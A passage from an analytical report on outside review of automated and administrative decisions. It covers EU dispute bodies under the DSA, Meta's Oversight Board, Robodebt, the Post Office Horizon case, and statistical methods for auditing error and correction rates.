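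Other bodies have similar problems. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. In cases where it needed a restricted post from the platform, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those decisions were for the user. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but this figure is hard to interpret for the same reason as the Centre's 88%.

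How quickly a user gets a decision depends heavily on which body they choose. The Centre took 65 days on average. Of the 50 cases that HateAid took to four bodies, 25 had no decision after 90 days. ADROIT, in Malta, decided none of its 11 cases, and RTR decided one of 14. A user would have had little way of knowing about these differences in advance. HateAid's sample is small and dates from the system's first year.

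### Whether platforms follow the decisions

Nobody has complete figures on how often platforms follow dispute bodies' decisions, because platforms don't consistently tell those bodies what they did. Appeals Centre Europe said platforms had followed about half of its decisions in 2025, according to *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc* in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna. By November 2026, it described the extent of compliance as unclear.

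User Rights keeps better records. In 64.9% of its cases, the platform ended up treating the post or account as User Rights had recommended. The figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted less often, 69% of the time at TikTok and under 7% at Meta.

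A right to outside review is therefore far more useful to a TikTok user than to a Facebook user, although the same law covers both. HateAid found that platforms removed the post after about 65% of the decisions in its cases, a rate HateAid called unexpected for a voluntary system. But most of those decisions came from User Rights, and HateAid had received none about Facebook.

Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that dispute bodies' decisions matter even when platforms don't follow them, because the decisions together reveal recurring faults. His main evidence is more than 1,000 disputes from three campaign groups, in which the Centre overturned 68% of decisions to leave reported posts online. The DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists following dispute bodies' decisions as one way to do it. Regulators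 could use that duty to put pressure on platforms. So far the duty has had little effect for the three groups, since the Centre knows of only a handful of their cases in which the platform complied.

The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, similarly concludes that the system is operating but depends on better cooperation. The problems it lists include the exchange of case information, fees and the implementation of decisions.

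### Meta's Oversight Board

Hughes was also the founding director of the Oversight Board, a very different body that Meta set up voluntarily to review decisions on its own platforms. The Board selects a small number of cases that raise wider questions and recommends changes to Meta's general policies.

Meta's Oversight Board issued more than 300 recommendations in its first five years, and Meta implemented 75% of them, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). In a case about a post that Meta had removed by mistake, the Board recommended telling users whether a removal followed a government request, a breach of Meta's rules or a government's claim that the post was illegal. Meta then made its notices more specific, according to its *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*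 states that over one year the share of users Meta notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 13% at User Rights, because a recommendation may require little of Meta, such as a clearer notice, and Meta has some say in what counts as implementing it. Still, the difference suggests that Meta finds it easier to accept policy advice than to reopen thousands of individual cases.

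A person with a suspended account has little chance of having the Board hear their case. Even if it chose a similar case, they might benefit only from a better rule later. The Board planned to try out reviews of account decisions in 2026, which would fill a gap in its coverage, but it still could not hear everyone. Platform users would benefit from having both a board that sets policy and a dispute body that takes every eligible case, because the two serve different purposes.

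### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Courts have the powers that dispute bodies lack, but they can still fail the people who appeal to them. When the Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit, it interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had not met every condition for the full amount could lose all of it. For years the courts accepted this interpretation, which left no room for individual circumstances.

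Suppose a parent receives €8,000 towards childcare and can prove that she paid 95% of the costs she declared. She would owe €400 if the authority reclaimed a proportionate share, but on the all-or-nothing interpretation she owes the full €8,000, the same as someone who never used any childcare.

This result was unjust. The judges were independent and could overturn the authority's decisions, but they upheld its error against these parents because they believed the law gave them no choice. Each ruling then made the next appeal harder, because officials could cite it and a careful lawyer would have to warn clients they were likely to lose.

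The judges had some reason for their position, because courts that soften a legislature's strict rule may be replacing a democratic choice with their own. Aristotle would respond by asking whether the lawmakers would have wanted a parent to repay €8,000 over a €400 shortfall. That question at least gives a court a reason to look for another reading of the rule before it accepts the harshest one.

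In 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing interpretation and allowed the authority to take account of individual circumstances. A new interpretation helps people whose cases are still open but doesn't by itself repay families who lost their cases years earlier or gave up without appealing, so the state has had to compensate them through separate schemes. An outside body that corrects its own mistake therefore also needs a way to reach the people it turned away.

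### Whether fees bias the dispute bodies

Whoever pays for outside review may influence it. Sullivan and colleagues report that all 11 bodies certified under the DSA were free to users in September 2026, and that platforms paid whether they won or lost. They argue that this rewards bodies for handling many cases instead of deciding them well. They write from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on the subject. Platforms would save money if fewer people complained, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

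A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec influenced the first draft of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and an outside dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. In the experiment, users paid a fee to complain and got it back if they won, while the platform paid only if it lost.

Such a fee discourages weak complaints. Suppose that getting a post restored is worth v to a user, the fee is f, and the chance of winning is p. Complaining is worthwhile if p × v is greater than (1 − p) × f, which means that:

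p > f/(v + f)

If the post is worth €50 to the user and they bear a €20 fee only if they lose, complaining is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 29%. With no fee, any chance of winning makes complaining worthwhile.

But the experiment assumed that the platform had to obey the decision. If it follows only half the decisions against it, a win is worth €25 on average, and the user needs a 44% chance of winning to justify the same fee. A fee also deters poor people with good cases, especially those who have just lost their income. The final law allows a nominal fee, but users can choose between bodies, so any body that charges one risks losing cases to the others. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026.

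Bias towards users is a more serious worry than volume. A body that depends on attracting users has a reason to please them. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a new Irish body, announced that platforms would pay the costs "for decisions found against them". If it receives nothing when the platform wins, it has an incentive to rule for users, the opposite of the incentive Medicare's WISeR contractors have, and a fixed fee would again be better.

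The DSA partly guards against this by capping fees at a body's costs and letting regulators withdraw certification from bodies that are no longer independent. The Appeals Centre's results are also evidence against a strong bias there. It sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the suspensions it reviewed, and in 69% of the disputes about misinformation that the platform had left up. These figures don't rule out a slight preference for users. Regulators could test for one by asking another body to decide a sample of the same cases.

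Platforms can also apply pressure. Gazeta Prawna reports that X, formerly Twitter, sued the Appeals Centre for defamation in Ireland after the Centre contacted it. The Centre expected to win, but a smaller body might hesitate to take cases about a company that sues. Public funding would make these bodies less dependent on platforms. It would help less in benefits disputes, because the state then funds both the agency and the tribunal that judges it.

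### Whether outside review comes too late

A person who has lost their income may not be able to wait for any of these bodies to decide. A claimant losing £100 a week would be without about £900 after 65 days, the Appeals Centre's average, and about £2,600 after 180 days, the DSA's maximum. Referring a question to the EU's highest court would add about £7,300 to the lost income. Back pay can replace the money, but it won't recover a home that the claimant's family lost in the meantime.

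One option is to settle cases as soon as the outside body contacts the organisation. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can change its decision before anyone rules on it. This ended 35.8% of completed cases, although the share was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. The Appeals Centre now offers users the same option. Early settlement helps only if the organisation rereads the file when the outside body contacts it, and an organisation willing to do that could have done so at the first complaint.

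The other answer is to pay people while they wait. If the invented agency paid all 100 people who go to the tribunal for 26 weeks, it would spend £260,000, of which £195,000 would go to the 75 who don't qualify. It could limit the payments to people who have no other income and whose case a tribunal judge considers arguable after a quick read of the papers. If that left 30 people, half of them eligible, the agency would pay £39,000 to people who don't qualify, and might recover some of it. The ten eligible people whom the judge left out would still wait for their money.

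## Using individual complaints to correct the system

A successful review or appeal corrects one decision. If the mistake came from a faulty rule or data source, the software will keep making the same mistake in other people's cases, and most of those people will never complain.

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers correct 180 wrong refusals in a year, short of the 240 it hoped for, and 90 of the 180 have the same cause. Some employers pay wages every four weeks, which makes 13 payments a year, so one month contains two. The software compares each month's wages with a limit, so in that month it counts twice the usual income and refuses people who qualify. This causes 1,000 wrong refusals over the year, and only 90 of those people get a correction by complaining. If the agency reopens every affected case, it corrects the other 910.

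### From one complaint to a general correction

The agency can find the other 910 only if its reviewers record why each decision was wrong. A note such as "Refusal overturned, income below the limit" gives only the outcome. Staff can look for similar cases if the note gives the cause, such as "Two four-weekly payments counted in one month".

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, makes the same distinction in *Understanding complaints root cause analysis*. In its hypothetical case, borrowers complain that a lender has sent them letters and charged them fees for missed payments when they had missed none. Refunding the fees would satisfy those borrowers, but the lender would keep sending the letters until it found out why its records were wrong.

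Reviewers can find the cause of a complaint by repeatedly asking why the problem occurred. FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024) gives the example of a customer whom a lender turned down because of a low credit score. The customer had expected to qualify because the advertising mentioned income and did not explain that credit scores mattered. The lender had not tested the advertising on customers because it had no procedure for doing so. The refusal itself may have been correct, so a reviewer who looked only at the credit score would have rejected the complaint without finding the problem with the advertising.

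Someone then has to group the complaints by cause. The agency makes about 15 corrections a month, so seven or eight would show the wage mismatch in the first month. In a large agency, each might go to a different reviewer, who would think it was an isolated error. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal a harm, but that someone must combine them before anyone can act on it. Statistics can help when the cause isn't obvious. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a public database of bad experiences and an algorithm that searches it for groups who suffer disproportionate harm. The algorithm correctly identified such groups in vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, using comparatively few reports. Staff would still have to find out why those groups were harmed.

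Next, the agency searches its records for everyone the fault could have affected. It should search for the cause rather than for people who resemble the complainants. The 90 might all work for one supermarket, but a hospital in another town might pay its cleaners on the same four-week cycle.

The agency should suspend the faulty rule before the search is finished. The mismatch produces about 19 wrong refusals a week, so a six-month search would add about 500. In the meantime, the agency can send the case of anyone with two wage payments in a month to an official. If the suspicion is wrong, the agency will have lost only some staff time.

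The agency should then reopen the old cases without waiting for people to ask. If it sent the 910 people a letter inviting them to apply again, they would face the same obstacles that stopped them from complaining. The agency already holds the wage records, so it can recalculate most cases, much as HMRC restored some parents' child benefit after a payroll check. At ten minutes each, the 910 cases would take about 152 hours and cost £4,550, or £5 per correction, compared with £150 for each of the 180 corrections that came from individual reviews.

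Officials may object that decisions have to become final at some point, or nobody could plan a budget. This is reasonable when the evidence has disappeared, but weak when the agency's own data contain the answer. A deadline for complaints is also hardly fair to people who had no way of knowing about the mistake.

Finally, the agency tells the original complainants what caused the error, publishes how many cases it reopened and how many it changed, and checks that new complaints with the same cause have stopped. By then it has corrected 1,090 of its 2,000 wrong refusals (54.5%), whereas individual reviews alone would have corrected 9%.

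### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices, had a similar fault. Benefits there depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often covered a longer period. The department divided the total income equally between the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings average A$500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the department would have concluded that she had hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. Under the earlier procedure, an officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt left the recipient to disprove the figure and added a 10% "recovery fee" to the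 debt.

The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by an Australian judge, repeats a count by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so the department lost on this point about four times out of five.

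In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, set out the problem in full. He put questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions ignored two of his questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it did not change its method or tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. Carney made five such rulings that year, according to The Canberra Times.

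Accepting each defeat let the department give up a single debt and keep using averaging, because the tribunal held first-stage hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal would have gone to a second stage, where the tribunal usually published its decisions. In May 2018 a departmental recommendation against appealing one case warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

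The department could argue in its defence that the law was unsettled because tribunal members disagreed, but an appeal was the obvious way to settle it.

Some officials may not have known how often the department was losing. The Commission found that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse decisions, although the law required the head to take account of relevant ones. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the Commission she had not read Carney's ruling and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Most of the 400 presumably had other work, but a few people recording why the department lost each case would have revealed the pattern.

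The same newspaper reported that the government took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 880 of those people. In each case the tribunal did what an outside body should do for the person who appealed, but this had almost no effect on anyone else.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The next year it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The department was therefore able to identify and correct the affected cases in bulk, but it did so more than three years after Carney's first ruling.

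### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the departments identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended a public platform for important first-stage decisions and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government said it accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

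In 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. Kyrou describes five parts of the legislation, then still a bill, that were meant to prevent another Robodebt:

- The tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems in its cases, and its president must report them to ministers and agencies.
- A senior panel can take a case that raises a significant issue, and other members must consider its ruling when they decide similar cases.
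- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems, and its reports go to Parliament.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to take part in a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy.

Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He admits that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering the applicant a favourable settlement. But he says the president could have alerted ministers and the Council at the same time, so settling one case would not have hidden the problem.

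That seems right, provided the president uses these powers. But the reforms he describes apply to later cases, and none requires an agency to look for people it has already wronged. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) says departments will consider feedback from customers and staff when they design policy, which is a much weaker commitment.

The Council is working again and has published a *Social Security Issues Paper*. There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether the reforms have changed how agencies decide cases. In March 2026, Kate Chaney (2026), a member of Parliament, was still calling for legislation on automated decisions in the public service.

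### The Post Office and Horizon

The sub-postmasters who ran British post offices could see only their own branches, whereas the Australian tribunal could see the pattern in its own decisions. Sub-postmasters did their accounts on Horizon, software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When a branch held less money than Horizon showed, the Post Office treated the software as correct.

Martin Griffiths and his wife bought a post office in Ellesmere Port in 1995. He used Horizon without trouble for years, but from about 2009 more and more shortfalls appeared. He sought help from the helpdesk for about four years, without success. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Case Illustrations* records his family's account that he was made to feel he was the only person with the problem. The inquiry heard the same complaint from many other sub-postmasters who had called the helpdesk.

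A sub-postmaster had no way to check such a claim. It would also have made people doubt themselves, and so less likely to blame the software. The Post Office and Fujitsu were in a much better position to compare branches. The inquiry notes that Griffiths's difficulties may have begun when a new version, Horizon Online, was introduced. They could have run a simple test by counting unexplained shortfalls before and after each branch changed versions.

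Such a count is useful only if the helpdesk records complaints neutrally. If staff can only choose between "user error" and "possible theft", the count will never show a software fault, however accurate it is. A better form would let staff record the cause as unknown, and someone would investigate when that category grew.

Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters and others who worked in its branches, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that some 236 people went to prison. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon could make errors but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon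 was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Employees of the Post Office and Fujitsu also knew that Horizon Online could go wrong.

Better record-keeping alone would not have been enough. Some people who received the complaints already knew of a possible explanation, and the Post Office had a strong reason not to look further, because its prosecutions relied on the software's data. An organisation in that position needs to send complaints about its software to someone who doesn't depend on the software being right.

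The sub-postmasters eventually had to piece the pattern together themselves. More than 500 of them sued together, and the Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. After the inquiry's first volume appeared in July 2025, the Post Office's chair apologised and admitted in *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". The software may still have faults. Williams had assumed that the version in use since 2017 was far more robust, but evidence from Fujitsu and current sub-postmasters made him less sure.

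### Why organisations settle quietly

Even an organisation with nothing to hide can save money by treating each complaint as a one-off. Suppose each person affected by the wage mismatch is owed £1,000. Paying the 90 who complained costs the agency £90,000, while paying everyone costs £1 million. The £910,000 difference gives a manager on a limited budget a reason not to ask whether the 90 complaints have something in common.

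A private settlement is often good for the person who gets it. The woman with the broken van would surely rather have her benefit next week than wait a year for a ruling that helps strangers. A ban on settling would make complainants wait longer so that other people's decisions could be corrected. But many disputes at User Rights, the Berlin dispute body, end in early settlements, and like Robodebt's unpublished decisions, these leave no ruling that other users could cite.

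A better approach is to let the agency settle a case without ending the inquiry into what caused the error. The agency would have to record the cause in every settled case and show that record to someone who isn't responsible for the budget, such as an auditor. An outside body could continue to investigate after the applicant has been paid, and neither side should be able to make the cause confidential. The agency would still save money by ignoring a pattern of errors, but there would be a written record that it had done so.

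### A duty to look for root causes

Rule DISP 1.3.3R in the FCA's *Complaints handling rules* (2024) requires British financial firms to take reasonable steps to identify and remedy recurring or systemic problems when they handle complaints. It suggests that firms analyse individual complaints to find common root causes, consider whether those causes affect other products or processes, "including those not directly complained of", and correct them where reasonable. The FCA's guidance also recommends that firms decide which causes to deal with first, report regularly to senior staff and keep records of their decisions.

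The best evidence on how this works is the regulator's review of 40 firms, published in December 2024. Most had a framework for finding the root causes of complaints, and those that used it typically then took some action. Some fixed system faults that had sent customers incorrect information. One replaced a manual verification check that customers disliked with an electronic one, then tracked customer feedback and uptake.

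However, many firms could not show whether their changes had made any difference. Some seemed to treat the finished analysis as the goal. One firm traced a rise in complaints to human error and offered its staff support, but didn't consider whether other customers were owed money. The equivalent in the wage example would be retraining the reviewers but leaving the 910 people unpaid.

The FCA mostly read policies, board reports and firms' own descriptions of what they had changed, so it may have missed good work that nobody wrote down. Paperwork can also make a firm look better than it is. The review shows that the rule has led firms to set up procedures and that some of them fixed faults. The FCA did not count how many decisions firms corrected because of the rule, and no such figures seem to exist. It is also unknown whether customers who never complained got their money back.

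### Error data at the US Social Security Appeals Council

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has published more figures. Someone who is refused a disability benefit can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge. The SSA's Appeals Council reviews the judges' decisions and can remand a case, which means sending it back for another hearing. People made these decisions, but the method would work equally well for software.

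For years the Council sent cases back for much the same reasons, and the judges kept making the same mistakes. Ray and Lubbers explain in *A Government Success Story* (2015) that Council members knew from experience what usually went wrong but had no data to prove it. In 2008 the Council introduced software that has its staff answer detailed questions about how each judge applied the rules. The list eventually grew to more than 500 questions, though staff answer only those relevant to the case, and by 2012 the Council could distinguish 170 types of error.

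In 2010, the reason federal courts gave most often for sending cases back was that a judge had rejected the opinion of the claimant's own doctor without properly explaining why. According to the SSA, this made up 15.7% of all the reasons the courts cited.

If one judge keeps making the same mistake, the Council can send that judge a short training module on the relevant rule. If nearly all judges make it, the rule is probably unclear, and the Council can ask the SSA to clarify it. When the data show something unusual, lawyers examine a sample of 60 or more cases.

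| Cases sent back for another decision | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the Appeals Council, as a share of the cases it completed | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| By federal courts, compared with the number of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

Ray and Lubbers present these figures as a success. The fall in the first row looks impressive, but some of it could be due to less thorough checking. The Council itself decides which cases to send back, and its staff went from handling about 100 cases each in 2011 to 146 in 2013. The courts' figure is a more independent test, and by 2014 it had returned almost to where it began. It is imprecise, though, because courts often send back cases that people filed in an earlier year. There was no comparison group, and Ray helped to run the work he describes.

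The SSA's inspectors also found that among judges who decided unusually many cases and approved unusually many of them, the share of decisions with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. This suggests that feedback can change how judges decide, though the SSA was also giving some judges fewer cases.

The benefit to people who were wrongly refused is less certain. Until 2015, the Council's random checks of unappealed cases mainly covered approvals, while a growing share of hearing decisions went against claimants. The Council also left the original decisions in its special samples unchanged, although it could refer some cases for a separate check, for instance if it suspected fraud. It therefore learned from old cases without correcting most of them, but the invented agency needs to do both.

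Error counts can also fall because the rule changes. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended giving judges more flexibility in weighing the opinion of a claimant's own doctor. The change may be sensible, but it would give courts fewer grounds to send cases back even if judges decided them as before.

### Listening too much to people who complain

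An organisation that learns from complaints learns most about the people who make them. Suppose the invented agency has two other faults.

| Fault | People affected | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread university grants | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Missing records for seasonal farm workers | 600 | 5% | 30 |

If the agency ranks faults by complaints, it deals with the students' problem first, although the other fault affects three times as many people. It should use complaints to discover faults, then use its records to rank them by how many people they affected and how badly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) similarly argues that a proposed national system for reporting harm from algorithms would have to adjust for differences in who reports and seek out minority groups.

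Retraining a statistical model on decisions corrected after complaints can make its decisions worse. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 people in each of two districts and is wrong about 100 in each. One district has a good advice centre, and 50 people there win a review. In the other, only five do. After these corrections, 5% of the refusals in the first district are recorded as wrong, but only 0.5% in the second. A model trained on these records would learn that people in the second district are less likely to qualify, and might refuse more of them. The agency should correct every decision affected by a fault before it reuses the data, and should not assume that an unchallenged refusal was correct.

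Few people complain about a wrong approval, so a system that an agency adjusts only in response to complaints will also tend to become more generous, including to people who don't qualify. The Appeals Council's checks of approvals had the opposite bias, toward strictness.

Some faults produce no complaints. The FCA suggests that small firms that receive few complaints listen to a sample of customer calls, follow some completed cases from start to finish, and ask staff which customers seemed confused. The invented agency could listen to a sample of calls from seasonal workers, but it would need an audit to estimate how many workers who never called were wrongly refused.

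## Auditing decisions and measuring whether review works

At the end of the year, the hypothetical agency knows that it refused 20,000 people, that 1,200 of them asked for a review, and that its reviewers changed 225 decisions. It can collect these figures for almost nothing. But it doesn't know how many of the 20,000 refusals were wrong, so nobody can tell whether 225 is a lot or very few.

### Request, reversal and correction rates

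The request rate is the share of adverse decisions that people ask to have reviewed, here 6%. The table uses assumed figures that the agency couldn't see. Of the 2,000 people the agency wrongly refused, 15% ask for a review, compared with 5% of the 18,000 it rightly refused. Its reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong refusals they review and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
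|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Never challenged | 1,700 | 17,100 | 18,800 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Reversed | 180 | 45 | 225 |
| Upheld | 120 | 855 | 975 |

The reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, is 225 out of 1,200, or 18.75%. This is nearly double the share of all the agency's refusals that are wrong, which is 10%. The correction rate, the share of all wrong decisions that the agency puts right, is 180 out of 2,000, or 9%.

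A refusal that a reviewer has upheld is more likely to be wrong than one that nobody challenged (12.3% against 9.0%). This is because people with a good case complain more often, and reviewers uphold 40% of the wrong refusals they see. The agency therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's agreement as proof that a refusal was right.

If the reviews are superficial, and reviewers reverse only 20% of the wrong refusals and 1% of the right ones, they change 69 decisions and the correction rate falls to 3%. The agency can then report that its reviewers upheld about 94% of the decisions people challenged, which could be mistaken for a sign of good decisions.

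An agency with much better software could publish almost the same figure. If it wrongly refused only 200 people, rightly refused 18,000, and had the original, more careful reviewers, it would receive 930 requests and reverse 63 decisions, upholding about 93%. The ICO's draft guidance recommends monitoring the outcomes of reviews, because frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. That is good advice, but infrequent changes don't show that the system is sound.

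The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, used a figure of this kind to monitor its internal reviews. *‘Outrageous interference’ with rule of law* (Bloomer, 2017) reported that one of its performance measures was for staff to uphold 80% of the original decisions. In the year to March 2017 they upheld 87.5%. Replying for the government in *Social Security Benefits*, Buscombe (2018) said that 80% had never been a target. She said the department had used it only to identify areas where initial decisions might not be good enough, and had since dropped it because it caused confusion.

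Her explanation is plausible, since many reversals can be a sign of poor initial decisions. But reviewers who know that their managers watch this number have a reason to uphold more refusals, whatever the number is meant for. A witness from the disability charity Sense later told a committee of the UK Parliament that tribunals overturned the decision in 76% of the cases they heard about two disability benefits. The department had already reviewed all of those cases. As with the Medicare appeals, that figure can't be applied to cases that never reached a tribunal.

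### Better reviewers or more requests

The correction rate is the share of wrongly refused people who ask for a review, multiplied by the share of their cases that reviewers get right:

15% × 60% = 9%

If the agency trained its reviewers to catch 90% of the wrong refusals they review, the correction rate would rise to 13.5%. If it instead doubled the share of wrongly refused people who ask for review, with the same reviewers, the rate would rise to 18%. Without more requests, even perfect reviewers could not raise the rate above 15%, because 85% of wrongly refused people never ask for review.

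More requests take more staff time. If requests from people the agency rightly refused also doubled, it would have 1,200 more reviews to do, at a cost of £27,000. It would correct another 180 wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse another 45 right ones.

When reviews are superficial, however, improving them raises the correction rate more than increasing requests does. Doubling the requests would raise the rate only from 3% to 6% and put many more people through a pointless procedure. Restoring the original quality of review would raise it to 9%. An agency needs to know both percentages before it can decide where to spend money, and it can't get either from its complaint figures.

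### Auditing a random sample

The agency can estimate its error rate for refusals by having examiners who had no part in the original decisions decide a random sample of the cases again. Suppose a computer picks 600 of the year's 20,000 refusals at random. If the examiners find that 60 of them were wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%.

A different 600 would have given a slightly different answer. For a share p in a random sample of n cases, the usual margin of error is:

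1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.1 and n at 600, this is about 2.4 percentage points. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that 7.6% to 12.4% of its refusals were wrong, which affected 1,520 to 2,480 people. If it repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would include the true rate. If its reviewers corrected 180 of the wrong refusals, the correction rate was between about 7% and 12%.

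The margin of error depends mainly on the sample size, so an agency that refused two million people would also need about 600 cases for the same precision. Either agency would have to examine four times as many cases to halve the margin. At an hour per case and £30 an hour, the invented agency's audit would cost £18,000. The agency should also pay the 60 people whose refusals turn out to be wrong.

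The examiners have to contact people, because otherwise they will miss the same facts the software missed. Some people won't answer, and replacing them with people who do would bias the sample. Someone who has lost their home, for example, may be harder to reach and more likely to have had a good case. Suppose the examiners can't reach 100 of the 600 and find 50 wrong refusals among the other 500. The share of wrong refusals in the sample is then between 8.3%, if the missing people were all rightly refused, and 25%, if they were all wrongly refused.

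Examiners also make mistakes. If they miss one in ten of the 60 wrong refusals and wrongly count one in twenty of the 540 right ones as errors, they will report 81 errors. The margin of error covers only chance differences in which cases are sampled, not examiners' mistakes. Two examiners could decide some of the cases independently, and a senior lawyer could settle those on which they disagree.

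The ICO recommends a written test plan that includes the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error. Writing the plan before the audit makes it harder for managers to stop testing as soon as the result looks good, or to decide afterwards that a certain kind of mistake doesn't count.

### Small groups with high error rates

A good overall error rate can hide a much worse one in a small group. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 refusals concern people who live on canal boats, and 80 of them are wrong because the software can't match a mooring to an address. A random sample of 600 refusals would include about three of these people. The examiners might find two or three mistakes in their cases, but these would be easy to overlook among 60 errors of all kinds.

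The agency should examine refusals of people on boats separately. There are only 100, so it can look at all of them in about 100 hours. It then has to weight the results by applying each group's error rate to the number of refusals in that group. Suppose it finds 80 errors in these 100 cases and 58 in 600 others. Weighting gives about 2,004 wrong refusals, or 10% of all 20,000. Simply adding the errors would give 138 out of 700, almost 20%, because people on boats make up a seventh of the cases examined but only one in 200 of the refusals.

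The agency can sample a group only after someone suspects a problem affecting it. Complaints, caseworkers and the tests on invented applicants can all help identify such groups. The agency should also take a separate sample of refusals that reviewers have upheld, since a single reviewer who misunderstands a rule may have rejected dozens of good complaints. The ICO recommends having a way to reopen such a "rogue" reviewer's decisions.

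### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An audit finds wrong refusals but doesn't directly measure how good the reviewers are. To measure that, the agency can slip invented complaints with known answers into their ordinary work. If reviewers reverse 30 of 50 planted wrong refusals, they catch 60% of the sample, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to distinguish them from reviewers who mostly rubber-stamp refusals and catch only 20%, but not to compare two decent teams.

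An agency that tests reviewers by planting incorrect refusals among their cases must plant correct ones too, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score. The agency needs the results for both kinds to check whether review removes more errors than it adds.

The planted mistakes should resemble real ones. An obvious error, such as an applicant aged 212, tests only whether the reviewer is paying any attention. A better test is a file in which every entry is plausible but the applicant mentions, in the middle of a long letter, that the car belongs to a cousin with the same name. The agency can build such cases from old complaints, after changing the details. It also needs someone to play the applicant on the telephone. Otherwise, reviewers who call to check the facts will discover the test, and it won't penalize those who never call.

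When an agency plants cases to check reviewers' work, staff may reasonably feel that managers are trying to trap them. It helps to tell staff about the practice in advance, though not which cases are planted, and to use the results for training before discipline.

One test at the start isn't enough. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the effect of seeing software's advice for the first time from the "habituation effect" of having seen it many times. They propose an experiment in which some people always see the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Results from those who stop can show whether people have lost the ability to decide without help. The invented agency has too few reviewers for such an experiment, but it can repeat the planted cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 in January and 20 of 50 in December, their catch rate has fallen by 20 percentage points. The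 margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, so the decline is probably real, though it barely exceeds the margin.

### Quality review of American veterans' appeals

An organisation can check its decisions for years without improving them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals against decisions about their benefits, usually disability benefits. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the decision.

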